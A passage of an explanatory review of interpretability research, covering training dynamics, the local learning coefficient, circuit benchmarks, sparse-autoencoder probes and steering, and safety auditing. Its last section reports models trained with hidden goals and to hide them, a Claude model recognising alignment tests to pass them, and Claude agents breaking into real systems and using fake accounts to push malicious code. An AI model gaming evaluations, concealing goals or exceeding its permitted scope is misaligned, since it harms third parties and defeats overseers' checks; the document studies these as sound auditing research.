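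Modular addition gives a clearer view because researchers know the algorithm. The network memorises the training sums long before it can answer new ones correctly, a delay known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network did with only the frequencies that its final algorithm uses, and how much it depended on them. These measures changed well before test accuracy did. The network built the general method gradually, alongside its memorised answers, although test accuracy alone suggests that it learned the method suddenly. Test accuracy jumped only as the network discarded the memorised answers.

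A sudden change in behaviour therefore doesn't have to come from a sudden change in the mechanism. But nobody could have defined these measures without first working out the algorithm.

### Suppressing a structure during training

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, observed BERT during training and also changed what it could learn. BERT learns to fill in missing words, and some of its attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relations. In a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head might attend from "nests" to "ugly" and another from "nests" to "builds". In ordinary training, this specialisation appeared abruptly, and soon afterwards the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

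Ablating the specialised heads in the finished model gives only weak evidence of whether the pattern matters, as Chen and colleagues explain. A vestigial head might still write something to the residual stream that other parts of the model have learned to cancel. Removing the head would leave the cancelling signal unopposed, and performance would fall even though the head contributed nothing to it.

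They therefore added a term to the training loss:

L = L₀ + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

L₀ is BERT's usual loss, the sum runs over pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalises the pattern and a negative λ rewards it. The table shows averages over three random starts after 100,000 steps.

| Grammatical attention | Loss | Accuracy on grammatical judgements |
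|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

The results support a somewhat weaker claim than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the pattern is necessary for handling complex grammar. Models trained with the pattern suppressed still chose correctly between two sentences 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these models represent some of the grammar in other ways. The penalty also discourages any direct attention between linked words, so part of the damage may come from the model having less access to information, rather than from the absence of specialised heads. Rewarding the pattern did not improve the judgements.

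Experiments on a finished network could not have produced the result in the last row. Briefly penalizing grammatical attention during training slightly improved the loss, but the improvement faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues think that grammatical attention competes with another useful strategy, which a model learns earlier if grammatical attention is suppressed. When they kept the penalty for too long, the usual sudden rise in grammatical attention never happened, even after they removed the penalty. Removing the penalty just as the other strategy was forming produced the worst models.

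### The local learning coefficient

Chen and colleagues had to choose a structure in advance, and Nanda and colleagues had to know the algorithm. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, offers a measure that requires neither. The theory covers statistical models, including neural networks, in which many settings of the weights produce the same function. Timaeus, an AI safety organisation announced in October 2023, has done much of the work applying it to interpretability.

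The central quantity is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how tightly the data constrain the weights. Let w* be the trained weights and V(ε) the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above the loss at w*. The LLC is

λ = −lim log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)], as ε → 0.

This λ is unrelated to the λ in Chen and colleagues' loss. If halving the permitted loss halves the volume, the LLC is 1. The LLC is lower when the weights can vary in more ways without raising the loss, because the volume then shrinks more slowly.

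Suppose a network has two weights and the loss is (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)². The permitted settings form a disc of area πε around (1, 1), so halving ε halves the area and λ = 1. Now suppose the loss depends only on the sum of the weights and is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². The settings (0.3, 0.7) and (0.9, 0.1) both give zero loss, and the permitted settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. Halving ε narrows the strip by a factor of √2, so λ = 1/2. The network still has two weights, but the data constrain only their sum.

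The LLC is lower when the loss stays flat, or nearly flat, in some direction, as with (w₁ − 1)⁴. This is easily confused with a gentle slope, which doesn't lower the LLC by itself. If the first loss were 100(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)², its valley would be much steeper in one direction than the other, but λ would still be 1.

Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a model with millions of weights. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used an estimator from earlier work:

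λ̂ = nβ (E[ℓₙ(w)] − ℓₙ(w*))

Here ℓₙ is the loss on n examples. The average runs over random weight settings w drawn with probability proportional to exp(−nβℓₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), where β sets how strongly the draws favour low loss and γ sets how strongly they stay near w*. The researchers draw these settings by repeatedly taking a small step that lowers the loss, adding random noise and pulling the weights back towards w*. If many directions are free, the noise mostly moves the weights without raising the loss, and the estimate is low. When the pull is very weak, the estimates for the two examples are 1 and 1/2, which are the correct values.

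The theory's assumptions hold less well in real networks. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is defined at a minimum of the loss, but researchers estimate it throughout training, when the network has probably not reached a minimum. They also cannot check their estimates for a transformer, because nobody knows its true LLC.

### Stages in a small transformer

The theory gives a reason to expect that learning happens in stages. For Bayesian inference, which weighs every possible setting of the weights by how well it explains the data, the preferred region is approximately the one that minimises

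nℓ + λ log n.

With few examples, the second term favours simple solutions, but accuracy matters more as n grows. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 0.08 and an LLC of 40. Bayesian inference favours the simpler one up to about 14,000 examples and the more accurate one beyond that. Real training uses gradient descent instead, so this result applies to it only by analogy.

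Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters and estimated its LLC throughout training. They divided training into stages at the points where the LLC curve briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model within each stage.

| Stage | Steps | Changes they found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | Learns which token usually follows which |
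| 2 | 900–6,500 | Uses positions, learns common phrases of three or four tokens |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads start to form |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, in-context learning improves |
| 5 | From 17,000 | None |

The heads that would later form the induction circuit had already begun to write to and read from shared directions in stage 2, before the circuit was visible in the model's outputs or attention patterns. The local learning coefficient fell during stage 3, which suggests that the model became simpler, but Hoogland and colleagues could not say how.

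Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It first learned to ignore the examples and predict zero, then learned to use them. After that, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, while its local learning coefficient (LLC) fell. Many weights in the transformer's final rescaling step went to zero in the same period, and the researchers conjecture that this explains part of the fall in the LLC.

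A single LLC for the whole network cannot show where a change happens. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) therefore varied the weights of one head at a time, keeping the rest fixed. They grouped the 16 heads of the same type of model by the shape of their LLC curves. The groups matched the types they had assigned from the heads' behaviour, such as previous-token heads and induction heads. In the second layer, heads that followed a simple rule had lower LLCs than heads that had memorised many phrases.

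The researchers can also measure a head's LLC on different kinds of data. The two induction heads had nearly the same value on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher value on computer code, which suggested that it specialises in the kinds of repetition found in code. Wang and colleagues also ablated each head. The examples that were most affected by ablating the head with the higher value on code did contain more punctuation and special characters than those most affected by ablating the other.

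The team also used the LLC curves to find a circuit that nobody had described. Some first-layer heads seemed to lose information about simple phrases midway through training. The team guessed that these heads had begun to pass information to second-layer heads instead. Path patching supported this for one second-layer head that closes brackets, which came to depend on the first-layer heads for nested brackets at about the time the team expected from the curves.

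### Susceptibilities

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, asked which patterns in the data each head responds to. Their measure, the susceptibility, is the rate at which a head's contribution to the loss would change if the training data shifted slightly, for example towards legal text. For a single token y after a context x, the susceptibility of head C is

χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L).

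The covariance is taken over random weight settings near the trained ones. L is the loss on all the data, φ_C is the rise in that loss when only the head's weights vary, and ℓ_xy is the loss on this one token. If changes to the head that raise the overall loss raise the loss on this token even more, χ is negative, and the head probably helps make the prediction. A positive value suggests that the head has no effect on the prediction or works against it, so Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average before they interpret the sign.

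They calculated these values for tens of thousands of tokens and every head in the same small model. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in a table of numbers. The largest pattern separated the starts of words from their ends and was similar for all heads. The second pattern divided the heads into two groups. One group was exactly the five heads that earlier studies had assigned to the induction circuit, mainly because of their attention patterns. The tokens most associated with this second pattern were those continuing a repeated sequence. The same division appeared in four separately trained models.

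This is good evidence that the method can find a circuit without using the heads' attention patterns. Baker and colleagues also report that the susceptibilities of individual tokens hardly correlated with the effects of ablation, so the method is not just another form of ablation. But the second pattern accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. The researchers knew which circuit to look for, and might otherwise not have seen why such a small pattern mattered. A third pattern partly matched the heads that close brackets.

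Timaeus researchers have since tried to run the method in reverse. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) starts from the relation dμ = χ dh, where dh is a small change to the mix of training data and dμ is the resulting change in the measured structure. Inverting this relation gives the smallest change to the data that should produce a chosen structure. Giving some tokens more weight in training made the induction circuit form earlier, while giving them less weight delayed or prevented it.

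In a second experiment, small transformers learned to recognise balanced brackets from data that two algorithms fit perfectly. One checks the nesting, and the other checks only that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, so it would wrongly accept ")(". Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that affected the LLC of one solution much more than the other and changed how often these appeared. This shifted the proportion of models that learned each algorithm. Like Chen and colleagues' penalty, this method intervenes on training, but it doesn't change the architecture or the form of the loss.

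### Comparison with circuits and features

| Approach | Unit | What it can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit analysis | Heads, neurons and the connections between them | The effect of removing or swapping a part, and sometimes errors on new inputs |
| Feature analysis | Directions in activations | Which inputs activate a direction, and what steering along it does |
| Developmental analysis | Sets of weights and stages of training | When a structure forms, and which data would speed it up, delay it or replace it |

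The approaches agree most closely on the induction circuit in small attention-only models. Attention patterns, LLC curves and susceptibilities all pick out its heads. But these models have no MLP layers, and the developmental studies come largely from one group of researchers. According to *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), earlier work on susceptibilities established the method only in very small language models.

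In a review of its work in 2024, Timaeus reported that it had scaled its main techniques to models with billions of parameters, which removed its main worries about whether they were practical. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested whether the results at that scale agree with a circuit. They studied how Pythia-1B, which has 128 attention heads and 16 MLP layers, closes nested brackets. They found a circuit of 26 heads and MLP layers using only interventions and other standard circuit methods. When they removed the directions that record which brackets are open, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random directions had little effect.

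They then measured the loss around each part's weights at 154 points in training. At the end of training, the parts' LLC estimates correlated fairly well with the effects of ablating them (rank correlation 0.64). On more natural text containing brackets, where the team had not identified a circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

A part's curvature is how sharply predictions respond to small changes in its weights. Over time, curvature mostly indicated when the model was changing, and much less which part was responsible. Changes in a part's curvature correlated at 0.51 with changes in the effect of ablating it, but the correlation was still 0.50 when Ji and colleagues paired each part's curvature with the typical ablation effect across the whole model. A measure closer to the LLC, which counts how many directions the data constrain, was more specific to individual parts, but it barely followed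 the growing importance of the parts in the circuit, with a correlation of 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these parts mainly became stronger along directions that the data already constrained.

One measure tracked ablation almost perfectly, at 0.97. It records how the predictions change when a part's whole output becomes slightly larger or smaller. Changing the output this way is close to a very small ablation, so the agreement adds little independent support for the theory.

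Ji and colleagues also criticise the usual way of estimating the LLC. In Pythia-1B, standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. Pulling the weights back towards their trained values strongly enough to prevent this made the estimate almost independent of the loss. If the same happens in other large models, some published estimates may describe networks very different from the trained one.

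### From a curve to an algorithm

Even an accurate LLC curve does not show what a network computes. As in the two-weight examples, every network whose loss depends in the same way on only one combination of two weights has an LLC of 1/2, whatever it uses that combination for. A commenter on Timaeus's founding announcement made the related complaint that "phase transition" often means only that a loss curve is S-shaped. A claim about the mechanism needs further evidence.

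Hoogland and colleagues concede that someone still has to interpret each change the LLC detects. But they reply that it can detect changes nobody has thought to look for, whereas the measures for modular addition depended on already knowing the network's algorithm. The circuit for nested brackets is the best example so far. Researchers used the curves to choose where and when to look, then tested the resulting hypothesis with path patching.

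*Patterning* offers another answer, because a researcher can use these measures to choose between two algorithms that the training data do not distinguish. But Wang and Murfet already knew both algorithms. To do the same for an unwanted mechanism in a large model, a researcher would first have to find it and work out what it computes.

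## Methods scored against known answers and simple alternatives

Wang and Murfet could check their results because they knew in advance which two algorithms their small transformers might learn. Nobody knows this for an ordinary language model. Researchers therefore score interpretability methods either on networks they build with known circuits or on practical tasks that simpler techniques can also attempt.

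### Networks built to contain a known circuit

*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer. Suppose a program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. First it marks every x with 1 and every other token with 0, which an MLP layer can do. Then it averages the marks, which an attention head can do by attending equally to all positions so far. On the text "x a x x", the network outputs 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. The programmer knows what each part of the network does, so they can check whether a circuit-finding method recovers the right parts.

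Compiled networks are less realistic than trained ones, and *Tracr* acknowledges that nobody is likely to compile a full language model. Training may also lead a network to store variables in overlapping directions, which compilation does not require.

*InterpBench* (2024) is a collection of 86 small transformers trained to contain circuits compiled from programs. During training, researchers copy activations between runs and reward the network for giving the output that the program would give after the matching swap. They also patch the parts outside the circuit and penalise any effect on the output. Without this second condition, training did not produce networks that implemented the circuits correctly.

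On these networks, ACDC identified the true circuits much better than methods that learn which nodes or edges to remove. It did about as well as EAP-IG, the version of attribution patching that averages gradients.

Success on these networks may not carry over to language models, because each network is tiny and contains only one algorithm. In a language model, many behaviours share the same heads, and when a researcher ablates one part, others may take over. *InterpBench* argues that the collection is still a useful worst-case test, since a method that fails on it will not give faithful results on the most advanced models.

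### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared methods on language models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Their tasks include the indirect-object task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. One of the benchmark's two tracks scores methods that find circuits, and the other scores methods that find where a model stores a particular variable.

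In the circuit track, each method ranks a model's edges by importance. The usual faithfulness score f depends on how many edges the researcher keeps, so Mueller and colleagues measure it at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The distance between circuit and model is then

∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk,

where C_k is the circuit that contains a share k of the edges. A perfect method scores 0. A second score, the area under f itself, rewards circuits that raise performance on the task. A circuit with f above 1 does better on the second score than one that matches the model exactly, but worse on the first.

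EAP-IG did best on average. Its distance was 0.03 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and 0.22 on the harder science questions in Llama, compared with about 0.75 for random rankings. But the distance is an integral over circuit size, and circuits with under a tenth of the edges cover only a tenth of its range. If a method's circuits failed completely below 3% of the edges and were perfect above that, its distance would also be 0.03. A low distance is therefore weak evidence about circuits small enough for people to read.

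The team also trained a network with a known circuit for the indirect-object task, following *InterpBench*. They used AUROC to measure how well each method ranks the circuit's edges above the network's other edges.

| Method | Distance from the model, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | AUROC, known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Patching every edge separately | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching with paired prompts | 0.03 | 0.73 |
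| Attribution patching with average activations | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Patching every edge gave the best result in GPT-2 small but ranked true edges worse than chance in the network with the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues note that they used fewer examples for this slow method, and that the effects of single edges may not predict the effect of removing many at once. The advantage of paired prompts over averages also disappears in the last column. Because the distance score uses paired prompts, it favours methods that search with them.

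These results weaken the argument that a method should be ruled out elsewhere because it fails on a known circuit. They also show that the two scores measure different things, since a set of edges can reproduce a model's answers without being the edges the model uses.

In the second track, researchers propose an algorithm and look for the part of an activation that holds one of the algorithm's variables. The score is interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA). DAS fits new directions to the variable. For the SAE, the team used published dictionaries and learned which latents to swap. They also learned which neurons (their term for single entries of the activation vector) and which principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) to swap. The table gives percentages averaged over layers.

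| What the researchers swap | Position of the right answer, Gemma-2 2B | Continent of a city, Gemma-2 2B | Carried one in addition, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions fitted by DAS | 77 | 75 | 54 |
| Single entries | 63 | 66 | 47 |
| Principal components | 52 | 63 | 37 |
| SAE latents | 51 | 64 | 38 |
| Whole vector | 44 | 48 | 35 |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) has an advantage because it learns its directions from the variable it has to find. Comparing sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents with single entries of the model's hidden vectors is fairer, because the same procedure selected both. The latents were no better than the entries, and often worse.

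No method did well at finding a variable for the carried one in Llama's addition. Llama may not compute such a variable, or may represent it in a way these methods miss. The attribution graph for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a different model, also contained no carrying step. A low score can therefore come from a wrong hypothesis about the algorithm as well as from a weak method.

Researchers have since improved on these baselines in a public contest using the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several circuit methods worked well, as did filtering out parts whose effects were unstable. In the second track, methods that used non-linear functions during training improved the scores substantially. Sutter and colleagues had shown that non-linear maps can fit even untrained networks, so researchers need to check these gains by running the same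 methods on networks that have not learned the task.

### Sparse latents against ordinary probes

Practical tasks can test a method without requiring researchers to know the correct explanation of the model. If an SAE separates a model's concepts cleanly, a probe that reads a few latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns than one that reads the whole activation, so it might do better when data are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a headline appeared on a front page.

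The experiments mainly used Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, the method being tested was a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two answers. The alternatives were five standard classifiers, including logistic regression, trained directly on the model's activations.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether a practitioner would do better with SAE probes among the available methods. They simulated someone who picks the method with the best score on separate validation data and then uses it, because comparing every SAE probe with every alternative on the test data would favour whichever side had more attempts. With plenty of balanced data, the simulated practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test result was slightly worse than without SAE probes.

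The SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement with as few as two training examples, or when one answer made up only 5% of the data. To test noisy labels, the team flipped up to half of them. They couldn't use corrupted validation data to choose between probes, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and it did no better.

On eight further datasets, the test prompts differed systematically from the training prompts, and logistic regression usually generalised better. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", the best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after the team translated the prompts into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that it would miss the phrase in French.

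Bricken and colleagues had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes that take each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the SAE probes won 19.6% of the time against probes that used only the last token. But the SAE probes had access to more of the text. When the team added a competing probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%, which suggests that part of their apparent advantage had come from the weakness of the alternative.

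### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on one safety task, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on harmful and harmless requests, some of which included jailbreaks (text meant to make a model ignore its restrictions). They tested the probes on requests from other datasets with different jailbreaks. Some test prompts contained a harmful request but only asked the model to do something harmless with it, such as repeat the text in capitals.

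An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and over 0.999 on the changed test set. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. An SAE probe using about 20 latents fitted the training data and worked on new examples of the same kind, but did clearly worse on the changed test set. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

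Another experiment shows that part of the problem is information the SAE leaves out. The team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. With the published SAE, this lowered the AUROC by only 0.002 on ordinary test data but by 0.048 on the changed data. A reconstruction can therefore seem adequate for a task when tested on ordinary data but prove less adequate when the inputs change.

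Smith and colleagues considered several other explanations, but their data do not show which is right. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would not provide a short list of latents for it. The SAE may also represent accidental patterns as cleanly as the relevant ones, so using few latents does not help exclude them.

The SAE did help the team find a flaw in their data. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, and one of the latents that best separated them from the harmful prompts seemed to detect question marks. The team removed such differences before the comparison, which probably improved the linear probe as well.

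### Steering against prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering as well as detection. The researchers took 500 concepts from the labels of published SAE latents at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, another language model wrote examples that contained it. The supervised methods learned from 144 examples, half with the concept and half without. For the SAE, the researchers used the latent whose label had supplied the concept.

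To test steering, the researchers gave the model ordinary instructions while adding the concept's direction to its activations. A judge model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score is their harmonic mean. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5, while one with scores of 2, 2 and 0 gets 0. A method therefore cannot score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" in every sentence. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose each method's steering strength and the other half to score the method.

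For steering, prompting the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse at both detection and steering than a direction computed as the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. A new method that Wu and colleagues trained for both tasks together was competitive on both, so the benchmark does not show that steering through activations must fail.

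### Choosing latents by their effects

A latent's label usually describes the texts that activate it. But a latent that responds to a concept doesn't necessarily make the model write about that concept, so the low steering scores may partly reflect a poor choice of latents. Goel, Kauvar and Turner examined this problem in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of May 2026, using features from a cross-layer transcoder.

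Researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active features that both seemed to represent "green". Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature's strongest connections led to later features for colour codes in programming, so they predicted that it would matter for the question "What is the hex value of green?". When they inhibited it there, the answer changed from the code for green to the code for blue.

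They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which could steer the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be the right one, on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5. It scored 0.457, hardly better than guessing, when it saw only the texts that most activated each feature. Showing it the later features that each one connects to improved the score to 0.381, and adding the words each feature directly promotes improved it to 0.355, which is still far from perfect.

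Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe *Steering LLMs?* as a partial rebuttal of *AxBench*. They used a supervised procedure to select and relabel SAE latents, and steering with these latents performed nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights. This suggests that the SAE dictionaries contain better directions than those used in *AxBench*. But the procedure needs labelled examples, and part of the original appeal of SAEs was finding useful directions without them.

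### What losing to a simple method proves

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to DeepMind's conclusions from its probing experiments. He argued that even if an SAE divided activations perfectly into understandable concepts, a probe that used only a few of those concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiments tested a claim about whether classifiers benefit from using only a few concepts, not a claim about SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that even the network's true features might give a probe only a small advantage.

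Nanda, a co-author of both studies, replied that he would have accepted a result slightly below the ordinary probe's, but that a large gap suggests the SAE did not find the right concepts. He stressed that he was relying on several failures, including known faults such as absorption, and not on this experiment alone.

Another commenter on the DeepMind post pointed out that a probe learns whatever the dataset's creators mean by "harmful", while the model may use a slightly different concept. An SAE that found the model's concept would then score worse than the probe because it described the model correctly. The commenter suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request it has only partly read. This would be a fairer test of an explanation, because the right answer would depend on the model rather than on someone else's labels.

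Marks would also accept a test in which people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a probe can use. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something close to this by having a language model rank eight latents by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUROC on changed prompts by 0.024 in the "living room" task and 0.052 in another. These gains were small compared with the drop in AUROC when the prompts changed.

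SAEs may be more useful when nobody knows what to look for, since training a probe requires labelled examples of the concept. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent's activations often conflicted with the labels, and many of the labels turned out to be wrong. Another latent, which responded to punctuation, showed that AI-written texts in a second dataset ended with a full stop more often than human ones. But Kantamneni and colleagues could also find both problems by examining an ordinary probe. These cases show that SAEs can help with discovery, but not yet that they are better at it than simpler methods.

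Marks sees more value in correcting a known problem when nobody has the data to isolate it. In one case, researchers had a classifier that predicted professions from biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the gender-related latents without needing examples that separated gender from profession. Later work found that deleting gendered words also did well. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than it looked, though he still thinks the approach could help where no such shortcut exists.

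An explanation can be true without producing the best classifier. Knowing that a network adds numbers by representing them as positions on a circle doesn't help anyone compute sums, because a calculator does that with less computation. An explanation can also be useful for a different task, such as designing other models. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers.

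An explanation of a network should improve some prediction about it, and one that improves none lacks one of the usual signs of being true. The account of the second "green" feature passes a small test of this kind, because the feature's connections led the researchers to a question on which the feature changed the answer. The claim that SAE latents are the model's own concepts has done less well. Based on that claim, DeepMind expected probes trained on SAE latents to keep working when the jailbreaks changed. They did not, although the team later doubted whether even a perfect SAE should have been expected to pass this test.

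## Use in safety work and the dispute over full understanding

AI companies use interpretability methods to look for hidden problems in a model before release and to investigate misbehaviour afterwards, although they have no complete explanation of any of these models. Researchers disagree about whether to improve these partial methods or keep working towards full understanding.

### Searching for a planted goal

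In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden goal through further training, then challenged researchers who did not know the goal to find it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have proved useful for finding hidden goals, but note that the investigators in this test had a dataset containing a small fraction of obviously suspicious training documents. Some solutions therefore amounted to an elaborate text search. When a model has an unplanned goal, its developer may have no documents that describe that goal. The later test of natural language autoencoders had a similar weakness when agents could search the pretraining documents.

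*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models. The team trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Some versions learned from example conversations and others from invented documents that described the behaviour. The team also trained every model not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if a judge model marked any guess correct.

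| Tools the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Conversation and writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Conversation and a prescribed start to the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Conversation and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools prompt the model in unusual formats, where it may reveal what it has learned to hide when answering as an assistant. None of them uses the model's internals. The helper model writes many varied prompts, and without it the same formats were no better than ordinary conversation.

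Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which were the models that had learned from documents and had weaker training against confession. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and SAEs added little on any type of model.

These scores depend partly on how well the agent uses its tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence and still not help, because the agent used it too little, could not separate the evidence from noise or failed to turn it into a hypothesis. The SAE tool also showed only which latents were active at one layer on 50 general prompts, so it might miss a secret loyalty that matters only in political conversations. The results are good evidence that clever prompting is the better choice for an automated auditor of this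 kind, but weaker evidence about what a skilled person could learn from the same activations.

### Steering against the recognition of tests

The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 dealt with a problem that nobody had planted. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. According to Nanda, Engels and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

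Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic steered the model because more realistic tests are hard to build, partly because the model can recognise text written by a language model. They calculated a direction for test recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activations. The measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. SAEs worked no better than this simple direction, although the DeepMind team would have expected them to make it easier to steer against such an abstract concept.

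If the steering worked as labelled, the result shows that the original 0% was not a reliable measure of alignment. Nanda, Engels and colleagues note that the direction could also contain concepts related to misalignment, so subtracting it might have caused the bad behaviour directly. They do not think this happened, but they consider it important to check. Researchers could subtract random directions of the same length to see how often a disturbance of that size has the same effect. They could also check whether the steering produces misbehaviour on prompts that the model does not treat as tests.

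Even if the direction is right, 8% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use. The steering only partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests, and full suppression might have produced a higher rate on these scenarios. The scenarios are also highly contrived, as the DeepMind team acknowledges.

The DeepMind team does not count this work as interpretability. They define mechanistic interpretability as using a model's internals to understand or explain its behaviour, and here the researchers mainly used the internals to control it. The experiment supports one causal claim, that something along this direction suppressed the misaligned behaviour. It does not show how the model recognises a test or how that recognition changes its decision. The causal claim was enough for the auditors, who needed to know whether they could trust the tests.

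### Investigations of real incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged and found no others as severe.

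In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 took over a stranger's machine and viewed one person's private information. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model realised its target was real. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model considered that the target might belong to an unrelated third party in only 1% of its written reasoning blocks. When Anthropic questioned it later, it described the machine as built for the exercise 79% of the time, and as a real machine that was still part of the exercise the other 21%.

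All of this evidence comes from the model's own words. The written reasoning is more useful than the later answers because the model produced it while acting. The later answers may be as unreliable as Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it adds numbers.

In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access while testing it on a security challenge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In one run it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came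 from better training or from the newer models recognising that they were being tested. What the models write may not be enough to settle this.

Lindsey's team faced this question with Sonnet 4.5, and a similar steering experiment could help answer it. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that his team has invested heavily in investigating these incidents because the answers often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

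### The pragmatic case

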